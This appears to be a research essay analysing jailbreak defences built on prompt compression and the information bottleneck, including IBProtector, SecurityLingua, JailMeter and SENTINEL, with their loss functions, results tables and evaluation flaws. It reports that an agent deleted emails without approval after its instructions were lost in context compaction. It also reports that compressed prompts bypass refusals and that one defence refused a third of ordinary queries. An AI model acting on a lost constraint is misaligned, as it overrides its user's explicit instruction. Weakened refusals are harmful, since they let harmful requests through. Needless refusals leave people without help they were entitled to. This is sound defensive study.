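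Here too, compression works better when it takes the question into account. On one reading test, Llama 3 answered 86.8% of questions correctly when QUITO-X compressed the text to a quarter of its length, and 65.5% when LLMLingua-2 did. For a question about where a kitten in a story lived, QUITO-X kept the phrase about a barn near a farmhouse. LLMLingua-2 kept mostly nouns, and the model answered that the kitten lived on a farm.

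This target would be a poor choice for a defence, because the question reaches the model uncompressed and the compressor keeps whatever helps to answer it. If the question is who the murderer is and the background is the novel, the compressor should keep the chapter with the confession.

Scoring words one at a time has another problem. Wang and colleagues split I(X;Y|Q) into a contribution from each word, given the words before it. These contributions add up correctly for the whole text, but not for a selection from it. In the example of the two coins that had to match, the first coin scores 0 bits and the second scores 1 bit. A compressor with room for one coin would keep the second, which gives no information without the first.

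The binary prompts that Nagle and colleagues used show how the question determines what a compressor can discard. One question asks whether a string of up to ten digits has an odd or even number of 1s, and another asks how many 1s it has. In principle, a single digit is enough to answer the first question, but the second needs a summary that distinguishes every possible total. A compressor that isn't given the question has to keep enough information to answer either one.

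When a long conversation is summarized, a narrow target can discard instructions that an ordinary user still needs. AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, periodically replace their history with a summary, a process called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that had to suggest emails for deletion under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The experiment went well until compaction, after which the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted emails without approval. On one of the test sets, summaries retained at most 28.6% of such constraints. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. These instructions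 are wrapper if the target is the task, but they are among the last things a compressor should drop if the target is the right response.

### Effects on refusals

General-purpose compression can also weaken a model's refusals. Nguyen and Lin tested compressors that turn a prompt into lists of numbers and, like LLMLingua-2, are trained to preserve the text. They compressed the full text of 156 harmful requests, so the model never saw the original words, and counted how many it refused.

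| Model and compressor | Refusals, original prompt | Refusals, compressed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Encoder | 96.2% | 36.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC-Encoder | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |

These were direct requests without a jailbreak. Nguyen and Lin argue that safety training teaches a model to refuse in response to particular patterns in its input, and that training a compressor only to reconstruct text does nothing to make it reproduce those patterns. Measurements inside two of the models fit this explanation. Harmful prompts normally produce strong activity along a direction associated with refusal, and that activity collapsed when the prompts were compressed.

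However, the compressed prompt still held a good deal of information about the harm label that the model wasn't acting on. Nguyen and Lin trained a simple classifier to find unsafe content in the compressed prompt, and used it to decide where to add a refusal signal. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this raised Mistral v0.2's refusal rate from 16.5% to 57.5%, its rate without compression, while refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero. A summary can be sufficient by the bottleneck's definition and still lead the model to respond wrongly.

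It is unclear how far this carries over to compressors that delete words. Their output is still ordinary text, which safety training covers, so I expect a smaller effect. The figures also include any reply that isn't a refusal, even a useless one.

Compression can sometimes stop a jailbreak for the wrong reason, by dropping the request and keeping the wrapper. In *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, Ma, Gao and colleagues studied methods that save memory by discarding part of what a model has stored about the tokens it has already read. Some attacks failed because they drew the model's attention away from the malicious question, and the compressor then discarded the question. This lowers the attack success rate, but the compressor could presumably also discard a harmless question set in a distracting story.

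### JailMeter and the bottleneck as an analogy

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the information bottleneck to the model's reply instead of the prompt. It tries to judge whether a jailbreak worked by removing "noise", meaning anything in the reply that doesn't bear on the original harmful question. Human annotators found that only 73 of 330 jailbreak replies without a stock refusal fully answered the question. Counting refusal phrases would have scored all 330 as successes.

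JailMeter splits a reply into short pieces, and a language model picks out those that seem to answer the question. Two further models score the selection from 0 to 1, one for relevance and one for conciseness, and explain their scores. The program combines the scores as

quality = relevance − β(1 − conciseness),

and revises the selection until the quality stops improving. A last model then decides from the selected pieces whether the jailbreak succeeded. It agreed with the annotators on 97.3% of the replies, whereas the best of the eight existing methods in the comparison managed 80.9%. Always answering "failed" would have scored 77.9%.

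JailMeter's formula resembles the bottleneck objective, but the method doesn't optimise that objective. Language models assign the scores, and nothing in the procedure estimates or bounds mutual information. Huang and colleagues describe the method as inspired by the principle and call its optimisation heuristic. Their test of β, which multiplies the penalty for length, supports that description. At β = 0, a true bottleneck objective would not reward leaving anything out, yet JailMeter's accuracy barely changed across eleven values of β, including 0. Huang and colleagues think this is because the written feedback guides the selection, while the scores mainly determine when to stop.

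The final judge alone was right 87.9% of the time. A single round of selecting the relevant pieces raised this to 90.9%, and the repeated feedback accounts for the rest of the improvement.

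## IBProtector: a compressor trained on a bottleneck objective

IBProtector is closer to a true bottleneck than JailMeter, because Liu and colleagues trained it on losses derived from the bottleneck objective. They minimise αI(X;S) − I(S;Y), where X is the prompt, S the shortened prompt and Y the expected response. This is the usual objective divided by β, so their default α of 0.5 means β is 2. The training uses substitutes for both mutual information terms, and these determine what the compressor learns to discard.

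### From prompt to masked prompt

The compressor, which Liu and colleagues call the extractor, is a small language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, with an extra layer on top. A prompt goes through four steps:

1. The extractor gives each token t a keep probability π_t between 0 and 1.
2. The program draws a mask, keeping each token with probability π_t, independently of the others.
3. It replaces every dropped token with a full stop.
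4. The target model, which is the chatbot under protection, reads only the result and answers it.

If a bookshop customer writes "Please tell me who the murderer is", the chatbot might receive "... who the murderer." Because the mask works on tokens, it can also remove part of a word.

This design restricts what the extractor can select. Each keep probability depends only on the token and the text before it. In the retirement dinner prompt, the extractor therefore scores the mention of the inspector before it reaches the customer's request, whereas a bottleneck rule can use the whole prompt. Because the draws are independent, the extractor also can't make keeping one word depend on keeping another. If two words matter only as a pair and each has a keep probability of 0.7, both survive 49% of the time.

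Training changes only the extractor, typically just its last layer. For each training prompt, the program computes the probability the target model assigns to the expected response after masking, then works backwards through the target model to find how each keep probability should change. A keep-or-drop decision has no intermediate values to adjust, so the backward step treats the decision as if it were the keep probability, a workaround called the straight-through estimator. This requires access to the target model's internals. For closed models such as GPT-4, Liu and colleagues outline a reinforcement learning version but did not test it.

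### A penalty that ignores the words

The substitute for I(X;S) is the compactness loss,

L_M = Σ [π_t ln(π_t/r) + (1 − π_t) ln((1 − π_t)/(1 − r))],

summed over the tokens of the prompt. The parameter r is a target keep rate, 0.5 by default. Each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the token's keep probability and a coin that lands on "keep" with probability r. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A token with π = 0.9 costs

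0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

A token with π = 0.1 also adds 0.37 nats to the loss, and one with π = 0.5 adds nothing. The slope of each term is ln[π(1 − r)/((1 − π)r)], which is negative below π = r and positive above it. The loss is therefore lowest at π = r for every token in every prompt. The formula does not depend on the word, so "the" and "murderer" add the same amount if they have the same π.

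With r at 0.5, the loss favours removing about half of each prompt's tokens rather than as many as possible. Blanking all of a 100-token prompt adds 69 nats to the loss, the same as keeping all of it, even though I(X;S) is zero when the whole prompt is blanked.

Liu and colleagues present L_M as an upper bound on I(X;S), but a small example shows that it isn't one. Suppose customers send one of two equally likely one-word prompts, "stock" or "murderer", and π is 0.5 for both. L_M is then zero. Half the time, though, the word gets through and identifies the prompt, so I(X;S) is 0.5 bits. The derivation assumes that the prompt affects S only through the mask, whereas the surviving words come from the prompt too. L_M does bound I(X;M), the information that the pattern of kept and dropped positions gives about the prompt. A valid bound on I(X;S) needs a second term for the words:

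I(X;S) ≤ I(X;M) + I(X;S|M).

Unlike Massoli and colleagues' penalty, L_M penalizes a GCG suffix no more than it does plain English, so if the extractor learns to remove the suffix, it learns to do so from the rest of the training objective.

The continuity loss discourages scattered masks:

L_con = (1/T) Σ |π_{t+1} − π_t|,

where T is the number of tokens. Keep probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.2, while 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.6. This loss is an average that never exceeds 1, whereas L_M is a sum that grows with the prompt, so at the default weight of λ = 1 it has little influence on long prompts. Liu and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 100 and found no significant effect on the defence.

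The informativeness loss takes the place of I(S;Y):

L_info = −Σ ln p(Y_t|X̃,Y_<t) + Σ D(f(X̃,Y_<t)‖f(X,Y_<t)).

X̃ is the masked prompt, Y_t is token t of the expected response, Y_<t is the part of the response before that token, and f is the target model's distribution over the next token. The first sum is small when the masked prompt makes the expected response likely. The second is small when the model's next-token distributions are similar for the masked and full prompts. The total loss is L_info + α(L_M + λL_con).

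For a trivia question, the two sums in L_info favour the same masks. For a successful jailbreak they conflict, because the expected response is a refusal but the full prompt leads the model to comply. Suppose the first word of a reply begins either a refusal or an answer, and the chance of refusal is 1% with the full jailbreak. For that word, the two terms add up to 4.6 nats if the mask changes nothing and 3.9 if it raises the chance of refusal to 90%. Their total is lowest, at 2.0, when the chance of refusal is about 28%, which is well short of a reliable refusal. In the tests, the models still refused most masked jailbreaks, possibly because a mask that weakens a jailbreak at all tends to stop it completely.

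### Stop words and signalling

Liu and colleagues changed the textbook objective to correct two faults, one of which is its preference for stop words. If "the" carries 1 bit and "murderer" carries 10, a summary can keep ten copies of "the" for the same penalty as one "murderer". *TimeX++* (2024), a paper on explaining predictions about time series, describes the same fault. Penalizing every token equally removes this preference, but then only L_info distinguishes one word from another.

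The other fault is signalling, in which the pattern of the mask reveals the answer. An extractor might recognise harmful bookshop prompts and keep only their first word, but keep only the last word of harmless ones. A predictor trained alongside it could then learn to give the right response every time from the word's position, even if the word itself was as uninformative as "please". *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) traces the trivial solutions of a similar objective to this problem.

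IBProtector's target model doesn't change during training, so it can't learn a new code from the extractor, but it may already respond to one. Chat models often apologise when a prompt makes no sense, so an extractor that recognises a jailbreak could get a refusal by garbling it, whichever words it keeps. Liu and colleagues argue that their modified loss avoids signalling because it is a general indicator of how well the masked prompt predicts the response. But both sums in L_info depend only on the reply, so a refusal caused by confusion can score as well as one based on the request.

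L_M limits signalling by bounding the information in the mask pattern, but the bound is too loose to matter here. A harm label needs only 1 bit, which the extractor can supply by always keeping one particular token in harmful prompts and always dropping it in harmless ones. This adds 0.69 nats to L_M.

The training data also make such a shortcut easy to learn. They consist of 1,200 prompts with expected responses: 400 PAIR jailbreaks, 400 GCG jailbreaks and 400 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Only the jailbreaks come with role-play or odd suffixes, so the wrapper is almost enough to tell whether the model should refuse. An extractor could fit these examples without locating a request.

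### Results on jailbreaks and trivia

Liu and colleagues trained one extractor for each of two 2023 models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. They tested each extractor on 120 new PAIR prompts, 120 new GCG prompts and 230 trivia questions. The table compares IBProtector with SmoothLLM and two other defences that alter the prompt, RA-LLM and Semantic Smoothing. RA-LLM deletes random tokens, and Semantic Smoothing, as used here, has the target model summarise the prompt first. SmoothLLM and these two defences normally combine several altered copies of the prompt, but here each used one.

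| Defence | PAIR success, Vicuna | GCG success, Vicuna | Benign answers, Vicuna | PAIR success, Llama-2 | GCG success, Llama-2 | Benign answers, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 82.5% | 97.8% | 67.5% | 27.5% | 98.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 68.3% | 24.2% | 90.9% | 43.3% | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| RA-LLM | 34.2% | 8.3% | 95.2% | 40.0% | 4.2% | 97.0% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 20.0% | 1.7% | 95.7% | 40.8% | 10.0% | 96.5% |
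| IBProtector | 19.2% | 1.7% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 0.8% | 97.0% |

IBProtector cut the number of PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna from 105 of 120 to 23, and the model answered only three fewer trivia questions. Each prompt takes about 4.9 seconds with IBProtector, compared with 4.6 with no defence and 9.3 with Semantic Smoothing. Teaching the target models to refuse evidently worked less well than changing what they read. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 1,200 prompts, PAIR still succeeded 62.5% of the time on Vicuna and 47.5% on Llama-2.

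The comparison with Semantic Smoothing is less favorable to IBProtector. On Vicuna, a plain summary with no bottleneck training let through 24 PAIR prompts, while IBProtector let through 23. IBProtector has a clear lead on Llama-2, where the summaries did much worse.

The attack success rates probably overstate how much harm there was to prevent, because they count any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. The list includes "illegal" and "As an", so a harmful reply can also count as a refusal. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found that SmoothLLM worked better when a safety model, instead of a phrase list, identified refusals.

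Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5, where 3 means the model engaged with the forbidden request. Undefended Llama-2 averaged 1.617 on PAIR. With that average, at most 31% of its replies can have scored 3 or more, yet 67.5% counted as successes under the phrase list. IBProtector lowered the average to 1.125, which allows at most 6%, so it still helped, but there were fewer successful attacks to prevent than the phrase list suggested.

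The benign test is easier than the one a deployed chatbot would face. Its trivia questions have no wrapper, and Liu and colleagues removed the models' system prompts for this test because the prompts lowered the answering rate. They also tried 100 short, direct, harmless questions with mild swear words, such as why procrastination is "such a pain in the ass", and found no significant effect from most of the filters. Neither test includes a harmless request inside a story, where dropping the wrapper could do the most damage.

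### What the masks keep

In the few masks that Liu and colleagues print, IBProtector doesn't keep the request and remove the wrapper as cleanly as the bottleneck account suggests it should.

In two examples of successful GCG attacks, compression leaves nearly all of the request and much of the GCG suffix, and the model then refuses. This fits the bottleneck account, since the model can still recognise the plain request. It fits the disruption account equally well, because GCG suffixes are fragile.

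A PAIR prompt that casts Vicuna as a hired intruder is harder to reconcile with the account. The mask keeps much of the role, part of the employer's motive and most of an instruction about how the reply should begin, but cuts the verb for the theft in half both times it appears. Vicuna still refuses, presumably because enough of the request is left.

Llama-2 refused another GCG prompt even without a defense. The mask removes the mention of the requested tool from this prompt but keeps the crime it was meant for. Given the masked prompt, Llama-2 suggests possible meanings for the garbled words before refusing.

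One PAIR prompt, about a content creator who wants to reach a larger audience, reads as harmless, and undefended Llama-2 responds with ordinary publishing advice. PAIR had presumably reworded a harmful request until no harm was left in it. IBProtector's mask removes or damages 10 of the 30 words, including the request for guidance and both uses of "content". Llama-2 then replies that the question is unclear and could be harmful, and declines to answer. Because the reply contains "I cannot", the phrase list counts it as a blocked jailbreak.

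Masking does less harm to a trivia question about a fried cornmeal snack. The mask removes or damages 9 of its 41 words, but enough of the ingredients remain for the model to name hush puppies. A question that lists a dozen clues can lose several and still be answerable, whereas the content creator's prompt stated its request only once.

Liu and colleagues also compared the masked prompts with the originals on two standard similarity scores. Both were above 0.75, about the same as when SmoothLLM alters 10% of the characters, and the researchers conclude that the mask preserves the original information. But altering 10% of characters leaves only about 59% of five-letter words intact. Resemblance is also the wrong measure for a bottleneck, because a compressor that removed a page of irrelevant story would score badly even if it kept everything that mattered.

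### Disruption or selection

The masks could stop jailbreaks by selection, making the request clearer to the model, or by disruption, damaging the prompt so that the attack fails. The information bottleneck explains only selection. The most direct evidence on disruption comes from a test in which Liu and colleagues varied the filler token that replaces dropped words.

| Filler | PAIR success, Vicuna | Benign answers, Vicuna | PAIR success, Llama-2 | Benign answers, Llama-2 |
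|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 19.2% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 97.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 16.7% | 96.1% | 10.8% | 95.7% |
| Unknown-word token | 12.5% | 92.6% | 8.3% | 92.2% |
| Space | 5.8% | 92.6% | 28.3% | 97.8% |
| Random token | 2.5% | 89.6% | 1.7% | 67.4% |

The choice of filler strongly affects the results, even though a filler contains no information about the prompt and the bottleneck objective gives no reason for the choice to matter. Random tokens cut PAIR's success on Vicuna from 23 of 120 prompts to 3, and on Llama-2 they left almost a third of the trivia questions unanswered. For each model, the fillers that blocked more PAIR attacks also left more benign questions unanswered, apart from one tie.

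Liu and colleagues report no significant difference between fillers (p = 0.54), but their test compares average ranks across all measures. A disruptive filler ranks well on attack success and badly on benign answers, so these ranks largely cancel out in the average.

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025), a study of models that read both images and text, distinguishes a "safety shift", which raises refusals for every query, from "harmfulness discrimination", which improves the model's ability to tell harmful queries from benign ones. Changing the filler looks mostly like a safety shift.

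RA-LLM gives a rough idea of how well random deletion works. Against PAIR, it achieved 78% of IBProtector's reduction in attack success on Vicuna and 54% on Llama-2. Against GCG, it achieved 92% and 87%. Selecting which tokens to remove therefore seems to add little against odd suffixes and more against fluent text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that work on the prompt, likewise cites published results in which SmoothLLM, with its full set of copies, brought GCG's success rate below 1% by randomly altering 10% of the characters. But RA-LLM removes tokens without inserting a filler, and it may remove fewer than IBProtector does, so these percentages can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of disrupting the prompt.

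When Liu and colleagues lowered r, the masks dropped more tokens, and both attack success and benign answering fell. They note that at a low r the model may reply that it is sorry but the question is unclear, which the phrase list counts as a refusal. Benign answering also fell sharply at a high α, because the compactness loss dominates and pushes every keep probability towards 0.5, so the mask keeps or drops tokens almost at random.

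The result at high α is some evidence that training matters, because the trained masks preserve trivia questions that random masking would ruin. But the extractor could achieve this just by dropping fewer tokens from prompts without a jailbreak wrapper. It would then be detecting jailbreaks and damaging them, and it might hardly matter which tokens it dropped from a jailbreak.

A larger extractor made little difference, even though it should be better at choosing what to keep. Replacing TinyLlama with Llama-2-7B, which is about six times its size, cut PAIR's success on Llama-2 from 16.7% to 15.0%, a difference of two prompts. Liu and colleagues also tried letting each keep-or-drop decision depend on the previous five, which led to the same trade-off as with the fillers. On Vicuna, the share of benign prompts answered rose from 96.5% to 99.2%, but PAIR's success rose from 19.2% to 24.2% and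 GCG's from 1.7% to 9.2%.

The missing control is a shuffled mask. For each prompt, a researcher would move the positions dropped by IBProtector's mask to random places, keeping their number and the full stops that fill them the same. If PAIR's success on Vicuna stayed near 19%, the protection would come from how much the mask drops. If it rose back towards 87.5%, the protection would come from which words the mask drops. The same comparison on harmless requests in stories would show whether the choice of words protects ordinary users.

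### The cipher test and later studies

Liu and colleagues also tested IBProtector on GPT-4 against attacks that put the request into a cipher. On 50 harmful requests, it cut the success rate from 56% to 24% for a Caesar cipher, from 30% to 18% for Morse code, and from 52% to 26% for a role-play that only pretends to use a cipher. However, they applied every defence before encoding the text, so that defences based on meaning would have readable input. A real attacker encodes the request before sending it, so the extractor would receive only the encoded text. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 complies less often when a request is damaged before it is encoded, but it doesn't show that IBProtector can find a harmful request in text that is already encoded.

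An independent test suggests that IBProtector makes models refuse harmless requests much more often than the trivia questions indicated. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included IBProtector as a baseline for its own defence, SENTINEL. The researchers ran 300 test cases for each attack and used a trained classifier to judge whether the attacks succeeded. They also tested 2,000 ordinary queries, a mix of trivia, general instructions and conversations, and another 2,000 from OR-Bench, a set of questions near the border between safe and harmful. GPT-4 judged whether the models refused.

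| Model and defence | PAIR success | GCG success | Ordinary queries refused | Borderline queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, none | 26.0% | 44.0% | 0.9% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, IBProtector | 3.0% | 1.0% | 33.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, SENTINEL | 2.3% | 5.7% | 3.1% | 34.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, none | 67.3% | 81.7% | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| Vicuna-7B, IBProtector | 31.7% | 17.3% | 33.1% | 68.8% |
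| Vicuna-7B, SENTINEL | 7.3% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 20.8% |

The protection largely holds up on Llama-2 and is weaker on Vicuna, where Chen and colleagues used a smaller version. Refusals of ordinary queries rose to a third on both models. If a third of those queries were trivia, and IBProtector blocked only 3% of the trivia on Llama-2, as in the original test, it must have blocked almost half of the other queries. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, so a well-tuned IBProtector may refuse fewer ordinary queries. But we would expect a gap this large between trivia and other queries if the extractor had learned to let through trivia rather than harmless prompts in general.

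SENTINEL also selects words, but uses them to decide whether to stop a reply. While the model writes its reply, SENTINEL repeatedly looks for stretches of the prompt and the reply that match in meaning. It scores the selected text for harm by measuring activity along a refusal direction inside the model, and stops the reply if the score is too high. The selected text never replaces the prompt, so a garbled selection can't make the model misread the prompt and apologise.

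Chen and colleagues also ran a random control for their own method, SENTINEL. They measured how well the token scores separate the words of the original request from everything else, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Matching often came close to 1, while random scores stayed near 0.5 and often let jailbreaks pass as benign, so selection matters in SENTINEL. Applying the same measure to IBProtector's keep probabilities would show whether its extractor finds the request.

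SecurityLingua came out a year after IBProtector. Li and colleagues compared it with a perplexity filter, SmoothLLM, Intention Analysis and two other defences, but not with IBProtector, so there is no direct comparison between replacing the prompt and adding a summary to it.

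## Intention summaries that leave the original prompt in place

IBProtector replaces the prompt, but SecurityLingua leaves it intact and adds its summary to the system prompt, after the phrase "The user wants you to". A bookshop chatbot would receive this line first, then the full page of dialogue about the retirement dinner.

### How the compressor learns to find the request

SecurityLingua's compressor is an encoder, a language model that scores the words in a text instead of writing new ones. It gives each word a probability of belonging to the user's intention, and the program keeps the words that score above 0.5. Unlike IBProtector's extractor, this encoder always selects the same words from the same prompt, and it can use the text on both sides of a word. It can therefore use a request to score the mention of the inspector several paragraphs earlier, if both fit within its limit of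 512 tokens. Li and colleagues split longer prompts into chunks.

Li and colleagues trained the encoder on about 221,000 prompts, about 122,000 of them benign. For long prompts, an assistant model extracted the part that expressed the intention. For short ones, it padded a plain request with extra context, and the plain request served as the compressed version of the padded prompt. GPT-4o refused to process almost three quarters of the malicious prompts, so they passed these to Mistral-Large and, in rare cases, to a version of Llama 2 with its refusals removed.

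An algorithm then turns each pair of texts into labels. It goes through the compressed version word by word and looks for each word in the original, searching outwards from the previous match and accepting near matches. Every word it finds is labelled "preserve" and the rest "discard". The encoder learns to predict these labels by minimising the cross-entropy,

L = (1/N) Σ ln(1/p_i),

where N is the number of words and p_i is the probability that the encoder gives to the correct label for word i. If it gives the correct label 90% for nine words out of ten and 20% for the other, the loss is 0.26, and the one bad guess accounts for almost two thirds of it.

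This loss has no bottleneck term, because it doesn't penalise the information the summary keeps about the prompt or reward predicting the right response. The length of a summary depends on what the assistant models extract.

We can still read the method as a bottleneck with the underlying request as the target Y if we assume that the assistants' extracts are minimal sufficient summaries, which identify the request completely and contain nothing else. The matching algorithm and the encoder, which decides on each word separately, would both have to preserve this property. The threshold of 0.5 also fits poorly because it gives equal weight to wrongly dropping a word and wrongly keeping one, whereas a bottleneck with a high β would keep many spare words to avoid losing one that identifies the request.

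The training data have one clear advantage over IBProtector's because many of the benign prompts also have wrappers, so the encoder can't rely on the presence of a story to predict the label. But in the padded prompts, the assistant added the wrapper to a finished request, so removing the wrapper loses nothing the request needs. An encoder trained on these prompts learns to discard context, even though the prompts people write may depend on it.

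### The pawn shop and the quality filters

Li and colleagues give an example that shows how hard the labelling is. The prompt opens with talk of an old friendship and mentions a plan for a shop that may not be legal. It then asks about using a pawn shop to sell goods "not obtained through the legal process". The annotated intention is "Advise on running an illegal pawn shop with stolen goods." The assistant was told to copy a continuous piece of the prompt, but it put the intention in its own words. The prompt never contains "stolen" or "advise", so selecting words from it cannot reproduce the annotation.

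Four of the ten words in the annotation are missing from the prompt. Keeping the other six in their original order gives something like "with illegal goods running pawn shop". The encoder could do better by keeping the phrase about goods not obtained legally, but that phrase depends on the word "not". If "not" scores 0.45 and is dropped, the system prompt will describe a pawn shop that sells legally obtained goods.

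For the retirement dinner, even a perfect extract would be "write the inspector's closing speech", which makes the request look harmless.

Two filters remove poor examples from the training data. The first uses the variation rate, the share of words in the compressed version that don't occur in the original. Li and colleagues drop the 5% of examples with the highest rates to remove content the assistant made up. An assistant also introduces new words when it states something the prompt only implies, as with "stolen". The pawn-shop annotation has a variation rate of 40%, so the filter may well remove examples like it. The encoder would then train on fewer prompts whose intention a reader has to infer.

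The second filter is meant to catch errors in the matching. It uses the alignment gap,

AG = HR − MR,

where HR is the share of the compressed version's words that occur in the original, and MR is the share of the original's words that the algorithm matched. Li and colleagues write that a perfect annotation has a gap of 0, and they drop the 10% of examples with the largest gaps. But the two shares, as printed, have different denominators. In another of their examples, a role-play of 91 words has a ten-word intention copied exactly from the text. HR is 1 and MR is 10/91, so this flawless annotation has a gap of 0.89. The pawn-shop annotation, which the algorithm can match only in part, has a gap of about 0.5 and looks better.

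If the training code follows the printed formula, the filter removes accurate examples in which a short request sits inside a long wrapper. Those are the examples a jailbreak defence most needs in its training data. Dividing both counts by the same length would remove this bias.

### Attack success, cost and exam scores

Li and colleagues tested SecurityLingua on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with four kinds of attack: PAIR, GCG, a collection of handwritten jailbreaks, and a random-search attack that combines a fixed template with an automatically chosen suffix. Each cell gives the success rate without and with SecurityLingua.

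| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0% → 0% | 71% → 0% | 34% → 2% |
| GCG | 3% → 0% | 47% → 0% | 4% → 1% |
| Handwritten | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Random search | 90% → 5% | 93% → 5% | 78% → 3% |

SecurityLingua lowers the average attack success rate from 35% to 1%. About three fifths of that drop comes from one attack, random search, and half of the twelve cells were already at 4% or lower without a defence. Random search also accounts for most of SecurityLingua's lead over its rivals. Across all the attacks, Intention Analysis averaged 10% and Erase-and-check, which tests many shortened copies of each prompt, averaged 4%. Without random search, the averages are 3.3% for Intention Analysis, 1% for Erase-and-check and 0.3% for SecurityLingua. Each cell covers about 100 requests, so Erase-and-check and SecurityLingua then differ by less than one request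 per cell.

SecurityLingua adds much less overhead than the methods that test many copies of a prompt. It adds 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds per prompt on average, while Erase-and-check adds about 9,000 tokens and SmoothLLM adds 4,260.

The 32 tokens are about 11% of the prompt's length, which is hard to reconcile with training data whose compressed versions reportedly average 72% of the original length. If the algorithm matched nearly all of the words in those versions, a well-calibrated encoder would give words an average keep probability of about 0.72 on similar prompts. Even if every word it kept scored 1 and every word it dropped scored just under 0.5, it would keep at least 44% of them. Either the test prompts were very unlike the training prompts, or 0.72 is the share of words removed. The two printed examples keep 11% and 16% of the words, which fits the second explanation better.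 A summary that kept 72% of a jailbreak would repeat most of the wrapper in the system prompt.

Li and colleagues checked whether the summaries do harm by giving GPT-4 four sets of exam questions in science, general knowledge and school mathematics. It refused none of them, and its average score rose from 69.7 to 72.0. Most of the gain came from the mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.5%. That baseline is oddly low compared with the 92.3% that Yeo and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1-mini on the same benchmark, so the test format may explain part of the gain.

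Exam questions have no story around them and sound harmless, so the test shows that a redundant summary does little damage. It doesn't cover prompts such as a novelist's request that sounds criminal when the summary omits the novel. SecurityLingua should do less damage to such prompts than IBProtector because the model still receives the full prompt, which can correct that impression, but Li and colleagues did not test it on them.

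### Why the summary adds no Shannon information

The model reads both the prompt X and the summary S. The information that the two together carry about the right response Y splits into two parts:

I(X,S;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(S;Y|X).

The compressor sees only the prompt. Once X is fixed, S is either fixed too or depends on random choices that have nothing to do with Y. Therefore p(y|x,s) = p(y|x) for every prompt and summary. The uncertainty about Y is the same with or without the summary, so

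I(S;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,S) = 0.

The pair carries exactly as much information as the prompt alone, in line with the data-processing inequality.

The consequence for the bottleneck is drastic. If we score the summary by what the model actually reads, the objective becomes

I(X;S) − βI(X,S;Y) = I(X;S) − βI(X;Y).

The second term no longer depends on the summary, so every bit in S raises the objective and the best summary is blank at any β. Taken literally, the principle implies that the developer should add nothing to the system prompt, yet the added line coincided with a drop from 35% to 1%.

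Shannon's quantities can't describe this improvement, because they assume a reader with unlimited skill, and the chatbot isn't one.

### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a particular kind of reader. One example is intercepted messages in cipher. They have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decode them, but they are almost useless to a reader who can't break the cipher. Decoding makes the messages useful without adding any Shannon information.

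The definition starts from a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. Each rule f takes an input x, or no input at all, and gives probabilities for Y. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best rule in the set:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[x](y)).

Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the reader receives X:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

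(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, which the rules may approach without reaching.) If V contains every possible rule, I_V is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller V, processing the input can increase I_V. Xu and colleagues also require that the reader can always ignore the input, so usable information is never negative.

Suppose half of the bookshop's prompts ask for the murderer's name, and half of those hide the request in a story that never uses the word "murderer". The harmless prompts don't use the word either. The reader can only check whether "murderer" appears in its input and attach a probability of harm to each case. It appears in a quarter of the prompts, all of them harmful. In the other three quarters, a third are harmful and 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain. The prompt therefore gives this reader

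1 − 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.31 bits

about a harm label worth 1 bit. Now add a summary that states every request plainly. The word appears in the input whenever the request is harmful, and the reader gets the full bit. The summary has added 0.69 usable bits and no Shannon information. If it exposes only half of the hidden requests, it adds 0.24 usable bits.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the general form of this comparison, a usable conditional information that measures what one variable adds beyond another for a limited predictor. For an intention summary it is

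H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,S),

which can be positive even though I(S;Y|X) is 0.

The definition lets the reader switch to the best rule for each kind of input, but a deployed chatbot is one fixed rule. It can't switch to a rule that ignores a bad summary, so a summary can make it worse on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that even under the original definition, the value for a single case can be negative. A developer could measure a summary's value by comparing the probability of the right response with and without it. If the summary raises the probability of refusing a jailbreak from 10% to 80%, it is worth 3 bits on that prompt. If it lowers the probability of the right answer to a novelist from 80% to 40%, its value is −1 bit.

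Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that when the set of rules has limited complexity, an estimate from a sample is close to the true value, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

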